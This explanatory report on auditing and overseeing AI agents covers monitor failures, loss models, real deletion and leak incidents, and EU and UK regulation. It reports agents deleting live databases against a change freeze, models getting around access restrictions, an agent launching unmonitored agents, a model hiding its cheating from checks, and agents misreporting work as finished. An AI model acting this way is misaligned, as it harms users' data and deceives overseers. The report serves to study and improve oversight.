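Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could audit them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 screened every message sent through the platforms in that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people whose job was to try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

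The result is reassuring about the 62, because people read them all. Thirty clean transcripts are much weaker evidence about the 378, of which up to about 35 could still be bad. That matters because Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired for such work. For the rest of the 133 million exchanges, the conclusion depends on how many dangerous messages Sonnet 5 overlooked, and reading the transcripts it flagged can't show that. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also concluded that other similar problems had become more likely.

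Mowshowitz describes two more gaps from the same report. A filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data was misconfigured for several generations of models. In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't monitor gave an agent an open-ended task, and that agent started other unmonitored agents. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted unrelated jobs. Rein and Kaufman investigated how much agent activity went unmonitored at OpenAI (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Constantin gives the estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring (*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, 2026).

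A monitor that has stopped running can look the same as one with nothing to report, because neither raises alarms. Regular test cases can distinguish them. If a working monitor catches 80% of test cases, it will miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so five straight misses almost certainly mean that something is broken. One test case a day on each stream of data would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap within a week. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends such tests and would treat even one miss as a sign of failure. That seems too strict for a monitor that normally misses one case in five, but it would suit a monitor that applies a fixed rule.

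The blog post also recommends keeping the logs running when someone turns off blocking, and comparing the number of runs that started with the number the monitor checked. This comparison needs no AI and no judgment about what counts as a failure, but it needs a complete list of runs from a source other than the monitor. Otherwise, a stream that nobody has registered will be missing from both counts.

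### Whether an occasional audit is enough

The argument that rare audits can deter rule-breaking if the penalty is large goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). For example, someone who would gain $100 from breaking a rule has no financial reason to do it if the fine is $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is above 1%. Authorities find this approach appealing because inspections are expensive and fines are cheap to collect.

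Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who can't see how a borrower's business is doing without paying for an inspection. In the basic model, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. The borrower can't gain by falsely claiming a bad year, because that claim triggers an inspection. With AI agents, the claim worth checking is usually that the task succeeded, because training rewards success. Most runs end with that claim, so an auditor who checked only those runs would save much less work than Townsend's investor does.

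Both models depend on someone who stands to lose from an inspection and knows it beforehand. An agent in use has no money to lose, and its run is over by the time the auditor finds the failure. The AI model behind it keeps behaving the same way until somebody changes it. Developers can build a penalty into training, as Gans and Holden assume, but the penalty works by changing what the AI model tends to do, and developers have to apply it before the model is in use.

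Models sometimes behave differently when they expect a check, though not always better. Mowshowitz describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat for high scores. It cheated less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, but when told that someone would look for cheating, it often tried to hide it.

If audits don't deter an agent, they prevent harm only when people act on the findings, such as by narrowing the agent's permissions, fixing a faulty tool or retraining the model. This changes how much auditing is enough. Suppose an audit reads 2% of runs and recognises 80% of the failures in them, so it catches 1.6% of all failures. For a person who responds to incentives, a penalty about 63 times the gain makes up for the low chance of getting caught. But an agent that keeps failing until somebody repairs the fault will, on average, have failed about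 63 times by the time the audit catches one failure, whatever the penalty. If the same auditor reads every run, the average falls to 1.25, plus any failures that occur during the repair.

Repairs have an advantage over punishment because one change can correct every copy of an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after its incidents, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, added a classifier to them, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The company also adapted the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. This precaution matters for any audit whose results feed into training, because a model that learned to avoid detection would lower *s* without failing any less.

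The organisation that deploys an agent can respond to penalties even if the agent can't. If the organisation has to pay for the damage, Becker's argument applies to how much it decides to spend on audits. Its incentive to audit weakens when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay, or when outsiders are unlikely to learn what happened.

Outsiders currently depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare the draft with internal records. According to The Next Web, the model found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published that criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the report but hasn't done so. Anthropic has also said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the three hacking incidents. US congressman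 Greg Casar objected in a letter to the company that nobody outside it can evaluate that claim as long as it withholds the logs.

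## Which failures can wait for an audit, and which cannot?

Whether a failure can wait for an audit depends on how fast the harm grows compared with the time needed to notice and stop it, and on how much of the harm can be undone. An organisation can probably live with an agent that produces 63 badly formatted reports before an audit catches one, but it may not survive an agent that deletes its customer database.

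### A simple model of the loss

The loss from a failure is roughly

loss = *hT* + *R*.

Here *h* is the harm the failure adds each hour, minus whatever the organisation can later recover. *T* is the number of hours until somebody stops the failure, including the time to notice, decide and act. *R* is the one-off damage that remains however quickly anyone responds, including the cost of repairs.

An online shop might use agents for three jobs (the figures here are invented). One agent makes a wrong edit to an internal report. Version control keeps every earlier version of the report, so undoing the edit takes about $100 of a programmer's time. Until then, the error wastes $5 an hour. A second agent misreads the returns policy and pays out ten wrong refunds of $40 every hour. The shop recovers a quarter of the money, so it loses $300 an hour. A third agent deletes the customer database, which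 has no backup. That costs the shop $200,000 in lost records and rebuilding, plus $1,000 in failed orders for each hour before anyone notices.

| Failure | Loss if stopped after 5 minutes | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit | $100 | $220 | $940 |
| Wrong refunds | $25 | $7,200 | $50,400 |
| Deleted database | $200,083 | $224,000 | $368,000 |

If the shop can accept a loss of at most *B* per failure, it has to stop the failure within (*B* − *R*)/*h* hours. With *B* at $1,000, it has 180 hours to stop the wrong edit, so a weekly audit is barely enough. It has 3 hours and 20 minutes to stop the refunds, which is too short for a daily audit but long enough for an alarm on the number of refunds or a monitor that follows the whole run. For the database, *R* is larger than *B*, so no audit is fast enough, and only a check before the deletion or a backup of the data would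 help.

Some losses build slowly enough to wait for an audit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month the machine lost money, partly because Claude kept selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. Someone checking the accounts weekly could have spotted the pattern while the losses were still small.

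The model treats *h* as constant, which is often too optimistic. A wrong figure in a report does little harm until a manager uses it to order stock, and restoring the report from version control after that doesn't cancel the order.

Average losses can also mislead. Fifty wrong edits a year, each found after a day, would cost the shop $11,000. A database deletion once every twenty years would cost about the same per year on average, but it could bankrupt the shop in the year it happened.

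### Deletions that took seconds

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite his freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but not how long Lemkin took to notice. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked, according to posts of 18 July that LatestLY (2025) reproduced.

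A similar case in April 2026 has a clearer timeline. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

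Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, which Crane spent the day reconstructing from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway did eventually recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the message reporting the recovery to 27 April, three days after the deletion.

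Few audits will be as fast as Crane's ten minutes, but even that was far too slow to prevent the deletion. PocketOS got its data back because another copy existed, but by then the rental companies had worked through a weekend without their bookings.

The evidence for other cases from 2026 is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, but the story is based on a post the developer later removed. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

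In October, a Swedish production company lost the finished cut of a season of a reality show, weeks before the premiere. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed human error. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again, but the broadcaster has moved the premiere to the following year.

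These cases also show that *R* is hard to know in advance. The Replit agent wrongly concluded that the data was gone. The television company had a backup that didn't work. Railway had off-site copies, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An organisation that wants to rely on audits should therefore practise restoring its data.

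### Publication cannot be taken back

Backups protect against deletion but not against leaks, where the harm comes from outsiders having copies. While OpenAI was using its long-running model internally, the model found a better way to train a small language model for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. It had been told to post the result only in the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions on outside access and also posted it to the contest's public page.

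OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already read it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing in the contest. Even a briefly public post can now reach other companies' agents as well as people.

The harm here was small because the contestants gained a useful technique and credited its source. If the post had contained medical records, removing it would have stopped later readers from seeing it but would not have erased existing copies. People who copy private data rarely cite where they found it, so an audit might never establish how far the records had spread.

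Some leaks are easier to contain. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token, which works like a password. The owner can cancel a token, which makes any copies useless. But anything someone did with the token before then may be permanent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial firms faced fast automated failures long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server then sent millions of stock orders while processing 212 small customer orders.

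Before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff later tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. *T* therefore included the time spent on a failed repair as well as the time taken to notice the problem.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, was already in force. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders before they reach an exchange if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. Brokers must also review trades afterwards and check regularly that the controls work. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined the firm $12 million. For instance, one internal account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

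Agents could use the same kind of control. A capital limit blocks any order that would push the total too high, regardless of why the order is wrong, so a supervisor's misreading of a request doesn't affect it. Under the rule, review after the fact supplements controls beforehand, which makes sense when a firm can lose $10 million in the time it takes to read an email.

Other parts of the rule are harder to copy. Every order has a price and a quantity, so it's easy to set a limit. A deletion has no comparable number, because one file may matter more than 10,000 others. A broker can also send all its orders through one checkpoint, whereas an agent with a shell and a few passwords has many ways to act. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Finally, a firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, even if it takes a loss, but it can't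 undo the leak of a document.

### Making an action safe to audit later

Whether an action can wait for an audit depends partly on how people have set up the systems around the agent. A recent backup would have reduced *R* for the online shop's deleted database by limiting the loss to whatever the shop had added since that backup. Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. Crane points out that Railway kept its ordinary volume backups in the same volume as the data, so one command could remove both.

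Delaying an action can bring *R* close to zero if somebody notices in time. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions made through its programming interface, which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. A member of Railway's staff explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. The PocketOS deletion came eleven days later. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

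The delay also sets a deadline for the audit. A daily audit would find every deletion while it could still be undone, provided the auditor recognised it. A weekly audit would find only about two in seven in time. The same approach works for publication if the delay comes before it, for example by holding an agent's public posts for an hour.

Spending limits cap *hT*. If the online shop limited its agent to $500 in refunds a day, wrong refunds would cost at most $375 a day after recoveries, so the shop could check every second day and stay below its $1,000 maximum. The limit has to apply to the daily total, because a $50 cap on each refund would not stop any of the $40 mistakes. Customers with valid claims would sometimes have to wait until the next day.

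Narrow permissions make some failures impossible. PocketOS created its token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete live data. Crane complains that Railway doesn't let customers restrict tokens to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project existed, but admits that "the path of least resistance" led to one with too much access. Both have a stake in who gets blamed, but they agree that the token had more access than it needed.

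The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and these didn't stop it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model, so that they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

In a staged release, a change reaches a few users or systems before the rest. OpenAI could easily pause its long-running model because only a limited group of employees had access to it. Releasing a faulty change to 1% of customers cuts *h* to a hundredth. But a rare fault may also take a hundred times as long to show up, and by then it will have affected about as many people as a full release would have before anyone noticed. Staged release still reduces harm after that, because far fewer people run into the fault while somebody is fixing it.

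*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded and that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. It adds that researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset. An agent that recovers well there may do much worse in a business where people have already acted on its mistakes.

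### How fast a stop has to be

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system also halts output if it fails itself, so a breakdown can't leave models running without a way to stop them.

Stopping has sometimes taken much longer. In the incident described earlier, when an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person responded to the alarm. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand. Raising and answering the alarm had taken 18 minutes, so *T* was about 168 minutes. With an immediate decision and a 35-second stop, *T* would have been under 19 minutes.

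Stopping a system faster helps much less when detection is slow. If an organisation takes three days to notice a failure, cutting the stopping time from two and a half hours to 35 seconds shortens *T* from 74.5 hours to 72, about 3%. Some failures stay hidden from the people affected for even longer. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and that OpenAI notified the authorities only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

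Thirty-five seconds is too long to stop the fastest failures, even if they are detected instantly. The PocketOS deletion would have been over in about a quarter of that time. If TechRadar's figures are right and Claude Code deleted files at a steady rate, about 16,000 files would have been deleted before a stop ordered at the first deletion took effect. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily cancel a command another computer has already accepted.

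### Why not review everything slowly?

Some actions can't wait for an audit, but having a person carefully review every action beforehand is expensive. At half a minute each, 10,000 actions would take 83 hours to review, or about $5,000 at $60 an hour. If 10 of them are dangerous and the reviewer catches six, roughly the rate in Yan's small experiment, each catch costs about $830. That would be well worth paying to save the online shop's database, but it is nearly four times what the wrong edit costs when an audit finds it a day later.

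Waiting can also do harm. If the shop's checkout is broken and losing $1,000 an hour, waiting two hours for someone to approve an agent's repair costs $2,000. The repair may need dozens of approvals, and an agent that stops for each one loses much of its speed advantage.

People then look for ways around the review. Many users of Claude Code and Codex responded to frequent prompts by switching them off or writing very broad rules, which also removed the check on the few actions that needed one. If a reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous actions it sees but half of all actions bypass it, it catches only 30% overall. Asking for approval less often could therefore catch more dangerous actions if it made people willing to leave the remaining checks on.

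The objection is right about actions that are hard to undo but not urgent. Deleting an old database is rarely urgent, so delaying it for 48 hours costs little more than the storage. The hard cases are both urgent and irreversible, such as warning customers about a dangerous product, where a false warning does damage and a late one may leave somebody hurt. Long delays and audits are little help in these cases. An organisation can prepare by approving the wording in advance and limiting whom the agent may contact, but somebody still has to decide quickly whether the warning is true.

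## What must people still do, in practice and in law?

Even when AI does the routine checking, people must still decide whether an urgent safety warning is true. They must also set what each agent is allowed to do, decide the cases that the AI supervisor escalates, read the audit findings, and take responsibility for the outcome. An organisation can do any of these jobs badly for months without noticing, because its agents keep working.

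### The work that delegation leaves

People mostly get the scope wrong by leaving things out. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents overstepped 143 limits, and neither the agents nor their supervisors had any way to find out about 132 of them. The person who configures a supervisor may not know the unwritten rules of the team that uses it, such as never deleting a colleague's branch. A scope can also go out of date. If a team hands a test server to another department, a rule that lists the server as trusted becomes wrong without triggering an alert.

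Escalations can arrive so often that approval fatigue sets in, or so rarely that the person has lost track of the work. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user about 3 of its 10,000 actions. At that rate, a user whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would get a question roughly every three days, often about a run they had stopped following. A team handling questions from a hundred such agents would get about 30 a day, enough to stay in practice, but it wouldn't know what each user had meant by "clean up old branches". An organisation may therefore need the team to sort the escalations and the users to explain what they meant.

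Audit findings can mislead if they rely on the agent's summary of its own run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise. A summary can also repeat an agent's unintentional mistake. An agent that misclassifies active branches as stale may still report "deleted 40 stale branches", so the auditor has to check whether they were stale. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions. Software can do part of this, for instance by looking up when each deleted branch was last changed.

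Someone then has to act on the findings. A manager whose team relies on an agent to meet its deadlines has a reason to treat a finding as minor, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing an overseer who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over a task, the person does less of it, and their skills for judging the agent's work fade. They also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what it implies. Both losses matter most when something rare goes wrong and the agent can't handle it. Someone who starts a job with agents already in place may never acquire the skills.

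The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk to guard against and don't measure how often it happens.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on older kinds of automation supports the claim about lost awareness, showing that people who have only been monitoring a system do worse when they have to take over. For generative AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, which falls far short of showing that they would miss a mistake in an agent's work.

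Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported, such as developers saying they feel distant from the code they have to review. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues document shortcuts, but a developer who skims code may still be able to read it closely. To show that skill had faded, researchers would have to test people repeatedly over months of overseeing agents, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but a decline within one session is a lapse of attention, which a break can remedy, rather than a loss of skill, which it can't. Findings from other fields make it reasonable to expect a lasting loss of skill among people who oversee agents, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

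Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a plan already under way. This difference makes the new job harder, but people could still get better at it, for example by learning which mistakes agents tend to make.

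### Keeping people able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to protect overseers' attention. Organisations can enforce breaks, move people between tasks and split long runs among several overseers. Before an important decision, the software can have the overseer record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or it can display the question "what evidence would change your mind?" To protect skill, people can regularly do the underlying task without AI.

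Organisations can also measure how well people oversee AI systems. If a reviewer's time per case keeps falling while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading. Planted errors are a more direct test, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The paper acknowledges that these measures have drawbacks. They are a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that the software times each case can leave the window open for longer. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

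Another view is that organisations should stop trying to keep people engaged throughout a run and save their attention for fewer, larger decisions. In half an hour, a person can answer sixty prompts at thirty seconds each or do three ten-minute reviews. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they think harder about larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They describe expert attention as scarce and recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together.

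Batch review is safe only for work that people can still undo. It also gives the overseer less contact with the work, so it could protect attention while making the loss of skill worse. That is a reason to combine batch review with regular work done by hand, but not a strong reason to keep the sixty prompts, because people learn very little from approving commands without reading them.

### What the AI Act requires

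The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which are either part of certain regulated products or intended for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Nearly all agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of those discussed so far are not high-risk. The oversight rules cover an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and sends rejections, but normally not a coding agent that deletes branches.

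Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to design those systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person doesn't have to approve every action. The rule is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

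Other articles divide the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The periods below are from the Act as adopted in 2024:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Logs | Design the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls, for at least six months |
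| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Monitor the system as its instructions describe, and suspend it if it may present a risk |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities |

Providers must specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as not clearly obliging deployers to put those measures into practice. A lawyer could answer that deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which may describe the measures. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) interpret the duty to suspend a risky system as absolute, whereas most of the deployer's other duties require only appropriate care.

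These obligations don't apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the rules may be hard to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it, which is hard to arrange in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that an agent that builds up memory can behave differently from the one the provider tested, and a log of its actions may not show why. The paper recommends keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that an auditor can tell ordinary variation from a real change. It argues that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its changes.

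### When review afterwards is not enough

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing a high-risk system's action afterwards is insufficient if the action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to assess what risk remains once its safeguards are in place. In such cases, it needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action or a limit on what the agent may do alone. If the remaining risk is acceptable without prior approval, the EU AI Act doesn't require that approval.

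If the recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer can correct the mistake while the job is still open, but not once somebody else has started work. A monthly audit would come too late for many applicants, and a pattern of wrong rejections could amount to discrimination. The employer could have a person approve each rejection, or hold all rejections until a person has reviewed them as a batch. Batch review would still happen before the harm, without interrupting anybody for each applicant.

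The paper also distinguishes permission from authority. A fixed rule can block an action that nobody may take, but it can't ensure that the right person has considered an action that is allowed. For example, an agent might approve most loans itself and send applications close to the cut-off to a credit officer. While it waits, it could continue with work that doesn't depend on those decisions. The paper reads Article 14 as requiring such case-by-case adjustment, and says no existing software fully provides it. That is a demanding interpretation, since the article mentions only proportionate measures, and regulators may require less.

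### Can an AI supervisor count as human oversight?

An AI supervisor can probably be part of the measures that Article 14 requires, but it can't replace the human overseers. The Act lets providers build oversight measures into a system, and nothing in Article 14 rules out a model that flags unusual actions, blocks them or passes them to a person. But the people assigned to oversight must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. If an AI supervisor approved every rejection the recruitment agent proposed, and nobody could see or reverse those decisions, the employer would have no human oversight.

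Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Presumably that includes an AI supervisor's approvals, so an overseer who reads only what the supervisor flags should know roughly how much it misses. This is an inference from the Article's text. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

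Data protection law already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's obligations take effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts organisations' use of solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Having a second model approve such a decision doesn't bring a person into it. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* summarises it, the organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains legally responsible, however autonomous the agent is.

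### Financial rules in Britain and Dubai

The UK has no economy-wide equivalent of Article 14. In finance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, applies its existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named people personally responsible for parts of the business. A bank can therefore choose how to oversee an agent, but it must be able to defend the result.

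*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work. They start as operators who use AI as a tool, and can become collaborators, then people who take its advice, then approvers, and finally observers who monitor outcomes within agreed limits. Replacing approval prompts with a supervisor agent or an audit moves a person from approver to observer. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the senior managers regime, though many were working out how to comply with it as they automated more. Firms had already told the Bank of England in February that keeping a "human in the loop" was breaking down as they used more AI, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

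Mills also recommends that the FCA use AI to supervise the firms. The system would monitor the market almost continuously and pass warning signs to human supervisors, who would still challenge firms and decide when to intervene. It is meant to catch problems that no single firm can see, such as many lenders turning away the same customers because they use similar models. The review notes that firms depend on a small group of mostly American models. If the FCA's system used the same ones, it might miss some of the same problems the firms miss. The recommendation isn't yet policy, and the decision rests with the FCA's board and executives.

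The FCA set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main concern is reportedly agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. The regulator also reminded them that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). In separate examples of good and poor practice, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

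The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority also issued a set of practices in November, but these deal with cyberattacks. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them as non-binding.

Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, has gone less far. Its *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) discusses how to control what agents may do, and what evidence can show that people are in control of them. It stresses that the danger depends on what an agent can access and the controls around it, as well as on the model's ability. But it states that it isn't regulatory guidance and creates no requirements, so firms in Dubai can treat it as an optional checklist.

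### Who answers when the checker missed it

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The nearest human protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a similar warning that the overseer under Article 14 could become a "liability sponge".

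In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that such a job encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a duty to watch the road and some control over the car through the brake, but Uber had designed a job that few people could do well for long.

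Someone who approves an agent's actions can end up in a similar position. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what they could see, how long they had and whether they had the authority to refuse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends recording what the software told the responsible person, what they decided and why. This record helps a regulator check that oversight took place and can protect an employee who received a misleading summary or whose manager overruled them.

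The organisation that used the agent will usually have to answer first for what the agent did. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results. A bank that blamed its supervisor agent would probably also be held responsible.

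How much of the blame the bank can pass on is less clear. Suppose it buys a payment agent from one company, a supervisor from another and audits from a third. The agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the supervisor approves the payments, and the audit finds nothing. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a faulty machine or a human agent generally depends on what the responsible party could foresee and what precautions it took. If the supervisor's vendor had disclosed a 17% miss rate, the bank could have foreseen that some bad payments would get through and should have had another safeguard. If the vendor had concealed the rate, the bank would have a stronger case against it, subject to their contract.

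The auditor's responsibility would depend on what it had agreed to check. An auditor that competently read 1,000 of 100,000 runs could easily have missed the payments, but missing them would be harder to justify if it had certified all 100,000. Contracts should therefore state how many runs the auditor will read, how it will choose them and what share of known bad cases it catches.

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should consider each company's contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent the harm, while the regulated firm keeps the main responsibility. They reason that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers are in the opposite position. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research, but the proposal hardly favours Microsoft because it would make suppliers share responsibility.

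They also warn that regulation can discourage good monitoring. A firm that barely checks its agents can say it didn't know about a failure, while a firm with detailed logs has produced evidence against itself. Regulators can reduce this incentive by being more lenient with firms that find and report their own failures. The UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond. A regulator could go further and fault firms simply for not measuring their miss rate, so that they gain nothing by not checking.
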